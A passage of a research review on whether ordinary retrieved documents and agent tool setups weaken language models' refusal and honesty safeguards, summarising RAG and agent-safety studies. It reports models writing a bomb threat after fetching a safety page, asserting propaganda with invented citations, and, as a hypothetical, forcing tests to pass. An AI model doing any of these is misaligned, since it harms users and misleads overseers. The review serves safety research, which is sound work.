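# Does Ordinary Retrieved Content Weaken AI Safeguards?

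## How retrieved text reaches a model and what safeguards it meets

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing, then train it to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline requests for help with serious harm. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), when a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Companies use RAG to answer questions from their own manuals, and search products use it to answer from the web. Coding assistants do something similar when they open a software project's files.

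The question is whether this added text, when nobody has tampered with it, makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests and less honest about what it does not know. On the face of it, it should do neither, because a model that refuses a request on its own has no obvious reason to grant it after a few harmless encyclopaedia paragraphs. One might even expect safer responses when the documents that shape them contain no unsafe statements. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) set out this reasoning in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* before testing it, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, call it the conventional wisdom. On this view, poisoned documents are the main worry.

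An and colleagues found that a safe model can give unsafe answers even when the documents it is given are safe. They also point out that developers have mostly designed safety training for requests without documents, so a model that responds safely to a question alone may not do so when documents are added.

### From question to answer

A model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, where facts are hard to look up or correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) combined this stored knowledge with a searchable text collection, which people can inspect, extend and replace. Replacing the collection with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining, and the answers were more factual and specific than those of BART, a comparison model. This method, known as RAG, still has much the same purpose.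 *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) says that it helps with factual questions beyond the training data but requires extra storage and computation.

The basic pipeline runs as follows:

1. Someone cuts the collection into passages. An and colleagues split English Wikipedia at paragraph breaks and joined short pieces until each had at least 1,000 characters. That gave them about 20.5 million passages, and they treated each one as a document.
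2. A user types a query.
3. The retriever scores the passages against the query and returns the top k, meaning the k best matches. An and colleagues used BM25, a long-established method that scores passages by the words they share with the query. Other retrievers, called dense, compare numerical representations of meaning.
4. Software assembles a prompt from an instruction, the passages and the query.
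5. The model generates an answer from that prompt.

In the third step, the retriever ranks text by relevance (how closely it concerns the subject of the request), regardless of whether it is harmful. A request about a dangerous subject therefore tends to bring back text about that subject, even from a collection that nobody would call dangerous.

An and colleagues write the pipeline as a formula:

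*r* = *G*(*i* + *D*ₖ + *q*)

Here *q* is the query, *D*ₖ is the set of k retrieved documents, and *i* is the instruction, for example to answer only from the documents. The plus sign stands for the template that joins these parts into one input, *G* is the language model, and *r* is its response. The no-retrieval baseline is *r* = *G*(*i*′ + *q*), where *i*′ is a different instruction, for example to answer from the model's own knowledge.

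One of the two formulas adds documents and also changes the instruction, so a drop in refusals could come from either change. An and colleagues kept the wording of their instructions as similar as they could, and they also ran a version that allowed the model to use both the documents and its own knowledge. The model *G* is the same in every case. Telling it to use only the documents removes nothing from its parameters, so an answer can still contain material that no retrieved passage supplied.

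The documents and the question also reach the model through the same channel. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Retrieved text may arrive inside a user's message or as the output of a tool. Software then turns the messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The response depends on the whole sequence, so even a paragraph about gardening can in principle change how the model responds to the question below it.

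Agents, which are models that take actions through software tools, repeat the cycle. The model calls a tool, perhaps to open a web page or a file. The software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, and this continues until the model signals that it has finished. An and colleagues describe a retriever as a special kind of tool. Agents differ in practice because their context, all the text the model has before it when it answers, grows with each step and depends partly on the model's own choices.

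### How much text

The amount of retrieved text varies widely. Five passages of 1,000 characters each fill less than two printed pages and come to roughly 1,250 tokens, using the usual estimate of four characters per token for English. A software repository of 40,000 lines, at ten tokens a line, comes to 400,000 tokens, about 300 times as much.

Some jobs do not fit into the context window (the most text a model can take at once). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model for long-running work on whole projects, in November 2025. The model uses compaction, which replaces the earlier context with a summary so that work can continue in a fresh window. In long ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI instead truncates the text, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and warns that users may not know which parts the model can still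 see. In very long tasks or conversations, the model may therefore no longer have the full original instructions, a problem that does not arise with five paragraphs of text. Findings from short inputs do not automatically hold for very long ones, or the reverse.

### The safeguards

Most experiments on this subject measure refusal. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on examples of harmful requests with suitable responses, or by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned requests to look up, and that tendency may weaken when the input does not resemble the training examples.

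OpenAI asks its models to withhold detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, even when the purpose is informational or historical. It allows some transformations of restricted material that the user has supplied. This exception is hard to apply to retrieved text, which is not clearly user-supplied, although the usual RAG task of condensing documents into an answer is much like a transformation.

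A refusal is also less clear-cut than it sounds:

- A model can give part of an answer. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its guidance on refusal style with "safe completion", which aims at more helpful and transparent responses near the boundary.
- A model can decline a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) treats this as a failure of RAG in its own right, alongside unsafe answers, and tests for it by pairing harmless and harmful queries with mixtures of harmless and harmful passages.
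- A model can decline because the passages do not contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate this inability from unwillingness, and they argue that only unwillingness is evidence of safety.

Honesty norms are a different sort of safeguard, because they can fail when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, which includes admitting uncertainty or lack of knowledge and avoiding false impressions, even those created through selective emphasis. Under these norms, a model given documents should abstain (say that it does not know, or that the sources do not settle the question) when an answer would be guesswork, and should not present its own additions as the content of the sources.

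For agents, the norm also covers reporting what they have not done. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who wants code edited so that its tests stop failing. If the model finds no good general solution, it should tell the user rather than write code that merely forces the tests to pass. It should also tell the user when it decides to withhold help. It need not give its reasons, but it should not present deliberately weaker work as its best. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its own document.

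System instructions are standing orders that a company gives the model when it builds a product, often out of the user's sight. A shop might limit its assistant to the shop's own goods. OpenAI's "chain of command" puts its own fixed rules first, followed by system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Askell and colleagues adopt the same rule for documents and search results. OpenAI makes a partial exception for code, because a user who asks a coding assistant for a new feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file and relevant code comments.

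These rankings determine whose instructions take priority. They help much less with a paragraph that contains no instructions. OpenAI also asks that lower-level content not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. By that standard, a model fails if it refuses a request presented alone but grants it after some innocuous paragraphs, even though it followed no hidden instructions. Both companies present their documents as aims. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

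Finally, a company can put a safety filter, often called a guardrail in papers, around the model. The filter is a separate model that labels requests or responses safe or unsafe. Common examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. In a RAG product, filters can check the request, the retrieved passages or the finished answer. When An and colleagues applied Llama Guard 2 to documents, however, it often labeled safe ones unsafe, which they attributed to its being trained mainly on model responses.

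Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend filters at all three points when the product warrants them. They also recommend selecting the documents carefully and including safety instructions in the system prompt. Their experiments leave these layers out and test only the behaviour that training built into the model. A rise in unsafe answers in these experiments shows that the trained behaviour has weakened, but how much harmful text would reach a user depends on the other layers.

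### What "non-adversarial" means

Ordinary content means documents, pages or code that nobody wrote or placed to manipulate the model. "Non-adversarial" describes this content, not the user. Experiments on refusal need a request to refuse, so most still include a user who asks for something harmful. In the study by An and colleagues, that user asks the harmful question directly and has no influence over the document collection. Tests of honesty do not need a malicious user, since they can use an innocent question that the documents do not answer.

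Two better-known threats fall outside the definition. In a poisoned collection, an attacker has added documents so that the retriever will pick them up and the model will repeat or act on them. In indirect prompt injection, someone has hidden instructions in a page or file in the hope that a model will read and follow them.

Ordinary content can still be harmful. An encyclopaedia covers weapons, poisons and frauds for good reasons, but some of its articles contain facts that a model should not turn into instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser test this with what they call an oracle document, which contains the answer to the harmful question. They note that such a document could represent a poisoned collection, but that it also represents the more common case of a collection that people believe is benign and have not checked closely. The definition therefore covers two situations that need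 separate treatment, one where the retrieved text contains the harmful answer and one where it does not and the model produces the harmful content itself.

Documents can also change what the right answer is. An and colleagues give the example of a collection of legal statutes. Answering a legal question from it may not count as unauthorised practice of law, one of the sixteen risk categories in their tests. They set such cases aside by assuming a fixed kind of use in which every test question should be refused, with or without documents. This lets them judge all answers by the same standard, but it also means that a higher rate of "unsafe" answers in a specialist product could partly reflect a sensible response to its setting, at least in categories like legal or financial advice, though not for help with a weapon.

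### Four views of the effect

Researchers and their results point to four different accounts of what ordinary content does to a model's safeguards:

- Any retrieved text weakens refusal, because the task of answering from documents takes the model away from the conditions in which it learned to refuse.
- Topic does the work, so that text close to a harmful subject loosens the model's restraint on that subject while unrelated text does not.
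- Length does the work, so that a long enough input weakens safeguards whatever it is about.
- The loss is small in strong models, and the tests themselves produce part of what researchers have measured.

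## The view that any retrieved text weakens refusal

In the spring of 2025, two research groups reported that models refuse less often when given retrieved text, even when the text is harmless. An and colleagues concluded that "even combinations of safe models with safe documents can cause unsafe generations". Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) went further in *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, writing that "the mere presence of retrieved content reshapes model behavior in structurally unsafe ways". On this view, the documents' topic, number and relevance to the question hardly matter.

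Both groups tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. How the groups designed their comparisons now matters more than the exact percentages.

### Safe documents, unsafe answers

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs that a retriever had picked for each question. The increase in unsafe answers was striking for Llama-3-8B, a small open model that Meta released in April 2024. It answered 0.3% of the questions unsafely without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them.

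The obvious suspicion is that the retriever brought back harmful text. Some of it was harmful, but An and colleagues judged 94.7% of the document sets safe. They could then compare Llama-3-8B's answers in the two groups:

| Document set | Share of all sets | Unsafe answers within the group | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 94.7% | 7.9% | about 7.5 points |
| Unsafe | 5.3% | 31.5% | about 1.7 points |

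Each contribution is the group's share multiplied by its rate, and together they give back the overall figure:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

Safe sets therefore account for about 82% of the unsafe answers.

The model was four times as likely to give an unsafe answer when the set of retrieved documents was unsafe, but very few sets were. If safe documents had left the rate of unsafe answers unchanged at 0.3%, the unsafe sets alone would have raised the overall rate only to about 2%. By the same arithmetic, a company that replaced every unsafe set with a safe one would still have had a rate near 7.9%.

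The calculation depends on the labels being accurate. Suppose that some sets labelled safe did contain harmful answers, and that the model answered unsafely 31.5% of the time with those sets and 0.3% of the time with sets that really were safe. About a quarter of the "safe" sets would then have to be mislabelled to account for the 7.9%. That would be a lot of error, though Wikipedia does have plenty of material that answers harmful questions, since Indira Saravanan and Fraser later built 987 such questions from answers they found in it. The comparison between the groups also assumes that their questions are otherwise alike. A question that retrieves a harmful paragraph may be more specific than average, or may be in an area where the model had little training.

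Low rates with documents need care too, since Gemma's apparent safety may owe more to trouble using the documents than to caution.

An and colleagues saw two kinds of behaviour when safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model used a harmless fact for a harmful purpose. For example, a fraudster could use a paragraph on how banks detect fraud to learn what to avoid. At other times the model added material from its own parameters, although the instruction was to answer only from the documents.

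These behaviours support the view to different degrees. A model can repurpose a fact only if the documents contain a useful one, so repurposing cannot explain why a model would refuse less often when the text is wholly unrelated to the request. A model could in principle draw on its stored knowledge whatever text it is given. This is also harder for a company to address, because inspecting the documents would not reveal what the model will add.

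Retrieval changed the pattern of failures as well as their number, which An and colleagues call a change in the model's safety profile. A list of weak spots made without documents may therefore not hold once documents are added. Retrieval did not always help attackers, since some existing red-teaming methods, which look for inputs that make a model misbehave, worked less well with it.

### Models alone, with Wikipedia and with the web

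Yu and colleagues studied agents that write their own search queries, using five models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 0.3-7B and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered alone, then as an agent with access to Wikipedia, then as an agent that could search the open web. The web agents used one of two software frameworks, Agno or AutoGen. For comparison with models whose safeguards had been removed, the researchers also tested an "uncensored" variant of each of the four open models, altered to suppress refusal.

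They recorded refusal rates along with scores for bias and safety, which run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). An LLM judge, Prometheus-7B, did the scoring. The harmful requests came from two published collections: 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, and 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena, a test written for web agents. These are the refusal rates on SafeArena for four of the models, with the Agno version of the web agent:

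| Model | Alone | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 0.3-7B | 86% | 57% | 70% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 70% | 57% | 73% |

The margins of error range from 6 to 11 points, so the drop for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia could be due to chance, but the other drops are too large for that.

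The table omits Qwen because one of its rows of refusal rates in the May 2025 version of the paper is probably a copying mistake. Its rates on XSTest and SafeArena are identical in all eight columns, including the margins of error. Two different sets of requests are very unlikely to match this closely, and Qwen's safety scores on the two sets do differ. The argument doesn't depend on Qwen, because the other four models show the same fall in refusal rates.

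In Yu and colleagues' results, most of the drop in refusals comes with access to Wikipedia, though they describe a steady decline as access broadens from nothing to Wikipedia to the web. Averaged over the four models in the table, refusals on SafeArena fell from 83% without retrieval to 63% with Wikipedia and 59% with the web. On XSTest, they fell from 97% to 83% with Wikipedia and were no lower with the web.

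A model that stops refusing a request does not always give a harmful answer. On XSTest, Llama's refusal rate fell from 98% to 86% with Wikipedia retrieval, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81, so some of the requests it no longer refused must have received fairly harmless answers. Safety scores fell further on SafeArena, where Mistral's went from 4.16 without retrieval to 3.25 with web search.

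According to the abstract, retrieval agents built on safety-trained models often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval. This holds mainly for bias. Across the four open models and two bias tests, at least one agent scored worse than the uncensored variant in five of eight cases. On the harm tests, this happened in one of eight cases, Mistral on SafeArena, by less than a tenth of a point.

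Bias scores are harder to interpret than refusals of dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues shortened the questions in one bias test into comparisons that suit a search engine, such as which of two groups is more likely to hold a certain job. A model that looks up and reports the statistics may lose points for an accurate answer.

The researchers also tried a safety prompt that told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before each search and to check its answer afterwards. This reversed most of the loss for Gemma, but Mistral's web agent refused no more often than before. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini refused less on XSTest with the safety prompt (76%) than without it (85%). Yu and colleagues conclude that such prompts help but don't fully reverse the loss, and they name a single exception, Qwen on one of the bias tests. Their table contains at least one more. On SafeArena,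 Llama's AutoGen agent with the safety prompt refused 82% of requests, the same as Llama alone.

The group later presented the work at NeurIPS as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, with further checks. One compared Gemma models of four sizes. On XSTest, the smallest model (1 billion parameters) refused 99% of requests without retrieval and 68% with text retrieved from Wikipedia. The largest (27 billion) refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, the gap was 58 points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. A gap remained at every size, as the researchers stress, but it was much smaller in the largest model.

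Another check used 250 harmless prompts, and web access made no measurable difference to Llama's safety score on them. This suggests that retrieval does not make a model produce harmful text unless someone asks for it.

### The proposed cause

The two groups give similar explanations for their results, both citing a mismatch between refusal training and the task of answering from documents. In a RAG prompt, a harmful request is a line or two among several paragraphs of encyclopaedia text. The prompt looks like a reading exercise, and the model has learned to handle reading exercises by finding the relevant passage and reporting it. It does not usually have to decide whether to answer at all in such exercises.

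Yu and colleagues particularly emphasise the agent's instructions, suggesting that being told to search the web, fetch results and summarise content steers a model towards completing the task and away from judging it. The later version splits this into two hypotheses. Retrieved content may change how the model interprets its role, from assessing a request to synthesising information, or the agent's instructions to retrieve and answer may outweigh any safety instructions it has.

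If the explanation is right, the subject of the documents should matter little. The first document should cause most of the drop in refusals, since one is enough to turn the request into a reading exercise. Safety training that includes retrieval should also restore refusal.

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in their own tests that search agents produced harmful output more often than the models they were built on, up to twice as often. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with access to a search engine on a mixture of ordinary and harmful questions, rewarding it for safe, helpful answers and safe search queries. Its harmful output fell by over 90% on three sets of harmful requests. That fits the proposed cause, although more safety training would probably have helped under almost any explanation.

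Another of their findings fits this view less well. Answers were substantially more harmful when the agent had issued unsafe search queries than when all its queries were safe. This is only a correlation, since a model already inclined to comply may also be more likely to issue unsafe queries. But if the mere presence of text fully explained the weaker refusals, there would be no particular reason to expect this difference.

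### The instruction changed too

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the documents. In their tests, An and colleagues also change the instruction, as their two formulas show.

A little notation makes the problem plain. Let *U*(*i*, *D*) be the rate of unsafe answers with the document instruction *i* and documents *D*, let *i*′ be the own-knowledge instruction, and let ∅ stand for no documents. The measured change then splits into two parts:

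*U*(*i*, *D*) − *U*(*i*′, ∅) = [*U*(*i*, *D*) − *U*(*i*, ∅)] + [*U*(*i*, ∅) − *U*(*i*′, ∅)]

The first bracket is the effect of the documents with the instruction held fixed. The second is the effect of the instruction with no documents present. For Llama-3-8B, the left-hand side is 8.9 points. The comparison does not include *U*(*i*, ∅), the rate with the document instruction but no documents, so either effect could account for almost all of the 8.9 points, or both could contribute.

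Testing the instruction without any documents would be awkward, because a model told to answer only from documents that are not there will tend to point this out. Unrelated documents are a better substitute. In experiments that keep the instruction fixed and vary the topic, such as those of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, random documents gave the safest answers. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) makes relevance central to its account.

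One comparison in the results from An and colleagues, between safe and unsafe document sets, kept the instruction fixed, so the prompt's wording cannot explain the gap between 7.9% and 31.5%. Either the documents had some effect of their own or the questions differed. This is evidence that content matters, but the claim that any retrieved text weakens refusal relies on the rise from 0.3% to 7.9%, where the instruction also changed.

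In the experiments by Yu and colleagues even more changed at once. Turning a model into an agent adds a description of its role, rules for using tools, a list of the tools and several rounds of searching. Their own results suggest that this packaging matters. The safety prompt raised the refusal rate of Gemma's web agent on SafeArena from 61% to 79%, and access to the web had lowered it by 27 points in the first place. A few sentences of instruction could thus undo two thirds of the loss while the agent kept its search engine. (The prompt may also have led the agent to search for different things, so the text it read was not necessarily the same.)

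The later version adds a test of Llama 3.2-3B with a dense retriever searching Wikipedia. This system refused 36% of SafeArena requests, while the original Wikipedia agent, which used the same model and encyclopaedia, refused 65%. The retriever and the surrounding software both changed, so the cause is uncertain, but a 29-point difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the presence of retrieved text explains nearly all of the effect.

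*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested Llama 3.1-8B on the same harmful requests in two formats, neither of which included retrieved text. The model refused 58% of the requests as an ordinary chatbot and 3% when they were placed within an agent's prompt.

To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, they looked inside the model. Earlier research had found that harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns of internal activity, and that the difference lies largely along one direction, which researchers call the refusal direction. Pan and colleagues measured how well this direction separated the two kinds of request, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time:

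| Input | Separation in Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Chatbot format | 0.927 |
| Role description added | 0.933 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 |
| Chatbot format, lengthened to match | 0.916 |

Most of the loss came with the tool specifications, the structured descriptions of the functions a model can call. Length explained little of the loss, since harmless padding of similar size barely changed the result. Two other small models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, showed the same pattern.

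The layout of the specifications mattered more than their content. Separation in Llama recovered to 0.885 when Pan and colleagues rewrote the specifications as plain text with the same meaning, but only to 0.776 when they kept the structured layout and replaced the words with nonsense. They suggest that this layout appears so often in models' tool-use training that it works as a cue to act.

An, Yu and their colleagues proposed a similar explanation, that the form of the task weakens refusal, but here it did so without any retrieved text. The agents that Yu and colleagues built also had tools, so the tool descriptions may have caused some of the weakening attributed to retrieved content. The finding applies less easily to the study by An and colleagues, who passed documents to the model in a plain prompt. It is still an open question whether an instruction to answer from documents has a similar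 effect there.

The loss persists in newer models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text, with and without tools. Tool use raised the rate of failed refusals for every model on every set of requests, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious model, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. These figures again measure the effect of the whole tool-use setup, not of retrieved text alone.

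A company deciding whether to switch on retrieval may only need to know the combined effect of the documents, the instruction and the tool descriptions, since documents never reach a model without some instruction about what to do with them. To fix the problem, the company also needs to know which of these is the cause. It should look at its collection or its retriever if the cause is the documents, but it can rewrite the instruction or the tool descriptions in an afternoon without changing the documents.

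### One document or many

The two groups got different results when they added more documents. An and colleagues found that a single document was enough to make answers less safe, and that adding more tended to make them even less safe. Yu and colleagues also found a marked change with one document, but little further change when more were added.

The researchers tested Llama 3.2-3B with Wikipedia. The simplest agent ran one search and read one document. A second agent ran up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents in each. Refusals and scores were clearly lower for the one-document agent than for the model alone, and only slightly lower again for the second agent. A third agent searched as much as the second but with better queries, which raised the share of relevant documents it found from 16.8% to 49.7% on a separate test. Its safety results were often slightly better than the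 second agent's. The researchers concluded that neither the amount of text nor the quality of the search was the main cause of the drop.

However, the steps in this comparison change different things. Going from the model alone to the one-document agent adds both a document and the entire agent prompt, while going from one document to many adds text and leaves the prompt largely unchanged. The first step produces a large drop, and the second makes very little difference. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the presence of retrieved content is what matters, but the same pattern would appear if the prompt had caused most of the drop and the documents little of it.

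The larger agent was also worse at searching than the one-document agent, which had found 26.7% of the relevant documents on the same test. The larger agent read more text, but less of it was relevant. If relevant text does more harm than irrelevant text, the lower relevance could have partly offset the effect of the extra text.

The result from An and colleagues is in one way better evidence for the view. Adding documents to a prompt that already contains some does not require a new instruction, so a rise at that stage has to come from the documents. It still does not show that any retrieved text weakens refusal. Five paragraphs are more likely than one to contain something that is harmful or can be put to harmful use, and they also make the input longer.

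Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. An and colleagues counted unsafe answers from a model that had given almost none without documents, so the count had plenty of room to rise gradually. Yu and colleagues tracked refusals and average scores in a smaller model inside an agent, where the first step had already produced much of the possible change. Settling the question would require testing one model with one instruction and one measure, and varying the number of documents separately from their subject.

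## The view that topic matters more than amount

Most experiments so far changed several things at once when they added documents. Two studies from 2026 kept the request the same and varied the topic of the added text. Their results favour the view that added text weakens refusal when it concerns the subject of the harmful request and has little effect otherwise. This view is narrower than that of Yu and colleagues, who called the loss of safety "largely independent of retrieved context itself".

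If topic matters more than amount, a short page on the subject of the request should weaken a model's safeguards more than a long page on something else. The page would not need to contain the harmful answer, since the model may already be able to produce it.

### The same request with different pages

*HarmURLBench* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) pairs 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. Each request has up to five pages, one for each stance towards the harmful behaviour. The stances range from opposing the behaviour, as safety warnings and fact-checks do, to providing what the request asks for. A language model rated every page from 1 to 5 for stance and for relevance, and the researchers kept only pages with a relevance of at least 3. Nobody had altered the pages to manipulate a model, so they count as ordinary content, although some contain harmful material.

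Nawal and colleagues then tested eight open models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, four of them from the Qwen family. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). All conditions used the same standard safety prompt.

| What the model had to work with | Average harm |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| A relevant page, fetched by the model after it received the request | 2.66 |
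| A relevant page, fetched by the model one turn before the request | 2.44 |
| An off-topic page, fetched by the model after it received the request | 1.72 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with the request alone to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page.

The most informative comparison is between the third row and the last. Each model had the same tool, request and instruction to fetch a page and answer from it, and only the page differed. Average harm was slightly lower with an off-topic page than with no page. The instruction therefore can't explain the difference between 2.66 and 1.72, as it could in the earlier comparisons. All eight models gave more harmful answers with the relevant page.

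The off-topic pages dealt with malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a well-known security flaw in Linux, and some gave detailed instructions. They were off-topic only because the request was about a different kind of harm. Dangerous text therefore made the models less restrained only when it was about the same thing as the request.

The rise from 1.80 to 2.66 can be written as a sum, with *H* for average harm:

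*H*(fetched) − *H*(alone) = [*H*(pasted) − *H*(alone)] + [*H*(fetched) − *H*(pasted)]

0.86 = 0.67 + 0.19

The first bracket compares prompts with and without the page, so it measures the effect of exposure to the text. The second compares two ways of delivering the same page and measures what fetching adds. Exposure accounts for more than three quarters of the rise. These figures are averages for relevant pages only. For off-topic pages, the left-hand side is −0.08.

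The kind of request made a large difference too. Average harm rose by 1.50 points for cybercrime and by 0.40 for harassment. It hardly rose for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the models already scored 3.14 without a retrieved page.

### Why a warning can raise harm

In the experiments by Nawal and colleagues, even pages that warned against a behaviour raised average harm, from 1.80 for the request alone to 2.25. Average harm was about 2.7 for the three middle stances and 2.91 for the most enabling pages, which supplied the harmful content. The warning pages therefore added 0.45 points, about 40% of the 1.11 points added by the most enabling pages.

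Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox and give two examples. In one, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but then wrote one after fetching a workplace safety page on how to respond to bomb threats. The page had nothing on how to compose them. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B fetched an article debunking a piece of war propaganda, then wrote an encyclopaedia passage asserting the propaganda as fact, with citations that did not appear in the article.

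They argue that a page about a harmful subject, even a disapproving one, activates knowledge the model already has. The model learned about the subject during its original training, and safety training later taught it to withhold that knowledge. The page makes the model more likely to continue with material on the same subject. An and colleagues had suspected something similar when they saw models add their own knowledge to safe documents.

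If topic matters more than amount, the harmful details should come from the model and not from the page. Nawal and colleagues checked this with two Qwen models and 100 requests for each. The warning page had raised the harm score for 26 of the requests to the 7-billion-parameter model and 28 of those to the 14-billion one. For these requests, they scored the page's text for harm as if it were an answer. The pages averaged 2.35 and 1.93, while the answers that were supposed to draw on them averaged 4.15 and 4.29.

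About 90% of the three-word sequences in those answers did not occur in the page. This is only limited evidence against copying, because any rewording produces new sequences. A better test used a version of each model without its tendency to refuse, which answered the same requests with no page. The answers given with the warning page shared more vocabulary with these unrestrained answers than with the page in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model and 10 of 11 for the larger. The samples are small, and two answers to the same request will have some vocabulary in common anyway. Still, together with the scores, these results make it unlikely that the models were mainly copying.

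Another result fits less well with the idea that the page works by activating stored knowledge. If it does, warning pages should do the most damage where the model has such knowledge. Answers were more harmful on requests that the unrestrained version could answer. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, a warning page raised the harmfulness score on 35% of the requests that the unrestrained version could *not* answer and on only 16% of those it could. Nawal and colleagues reply that the requests it could answer already had high scores without a page, which left less room for a rise. That may be right, but it means that these results do little to show whether the page activates stored knowledge.

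They also tried changing the page itself. For 50 requests per model, they measured how much probability the model gave to starting its answer with a word typical of a refusal:

| Input | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| With the warning page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| With the warning page, its harmful-subject words replaced by neutral ones | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| With an unrelated article of the same length | 0.77 | 0.79 |

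Replacing the words about the subject in the warning page, while keeping its structure and disapproving tone, restored most of the model's refusals. An unrelated article of the same length, retrieved through the same tool, weakened refusal only modestly. These results are the most direct evidence that the words about the subject weaken refusal.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret because Nawal and colleagues chose requests for which the warning page had already raised harm, which made a large fall in refusal likely. It is also unclear how they chose these requests, since they say the 50 came from the same pool of 100, where only 26 and 28 requests met the description. The unrelated article also slightly lowered the probability of refusal in both models, so text in general may have a small effect.

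### What fetching adds

Average harm was 0.19 higher when the model fetched the page itself than when the page was pasted in. The tool descriptions could explain this difference, since Pan and colleagues found that such descriptions weaken refusal in small models even without any retrieved text. Nawal and colleagues' DEFER condition helps to rule this out. In DEFER, the user first asks the model only to fetch a page, then makes the harmful request in the next turn. The tool, its description, the system prompt and the page are the same as in the ordinary fetching condition.

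DEFER lowered average harm from 2.66 to 2.44, about the same as with a pasted page. The extra harm should have remained if the presence of tool descriptions alone had caused it. Nawal and colleagues conclude that timing matters. They call the effect "commitment bias", meaning that a model that has already started to act on a harmful request by fetching a page for it is less likely to refuse afterwards.

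They also tested some other explanations:

- The second turn might just give the model another chance to refuse. In six of the models, with the most enabling pages, a harmless opening exchange before the ordinary fetch-and-answer request lowered harm by 0.10, while DEFER lowered it by 0.29. An extra turn could therefore explain about a third of the benefit.
- The page might lose influence as the conversation moves on. With the same six models and the same pages, one unrelated question between the fetch and the request lowered harm by a further 0.11, but a second lowered it by only 0.02.
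- The labels that mark text as the output of a tool might matter. Using pages of all five stances, the researchers pasted the page in with those labels but without a real tool call, and eight of nine models still gave more harmful answers when they fetched the page.

The experiments show only that the order of events matters, although the name suggests a psychological process. Another possible explanation is that a model evaluates a request more carefully when it doesn't have to run a tool in the same turn. A result on harmless trivia questions gives this some support. Seven models, each given 94 questions, averaged 68.5% accuracy when they fetched and answered in one turn, and 85.0% with DEFER. Doing both at once seems to have made the models worse at answering as well as at refusing.

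Within the Qwen family, the gap between ordinary fetching and DEFER narrowed from 0.41 points for the smallest model to 0.21 for the largest. The average gap also shrank from 0.22 to 0.12 when the pages were off-topic.

A company could use this design where it knows the source in advance, for instance when a user uploads a report and then asks about it. It is harder to use in web search, where the question determines which pages to fetch. The software would need to search in a separate step and give the model the pages before the question. Even then, most of the problem would remain, because average harm with DEFER was still 0.64 points higher than without a page.

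### With and without the answer

Relevant pages often contain part of the answer, which makes it difficult to separate a page's subject from the information it gives. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built their test around this distinction. They put 346 of their Wikipedia-based harmful questions to five open models under four conditions:

- no documents;
- an oracle document, which contained the answer;
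- on-topic documents, which were about the same subject but did not contain the answer;
- random documents on harmless subjects such as gardening or rivers.

The researchers supplied the documents directly, so retriever quality could not affect the results. They told the models to use only the documents when these were provided, and only their own knowledge otherwise.

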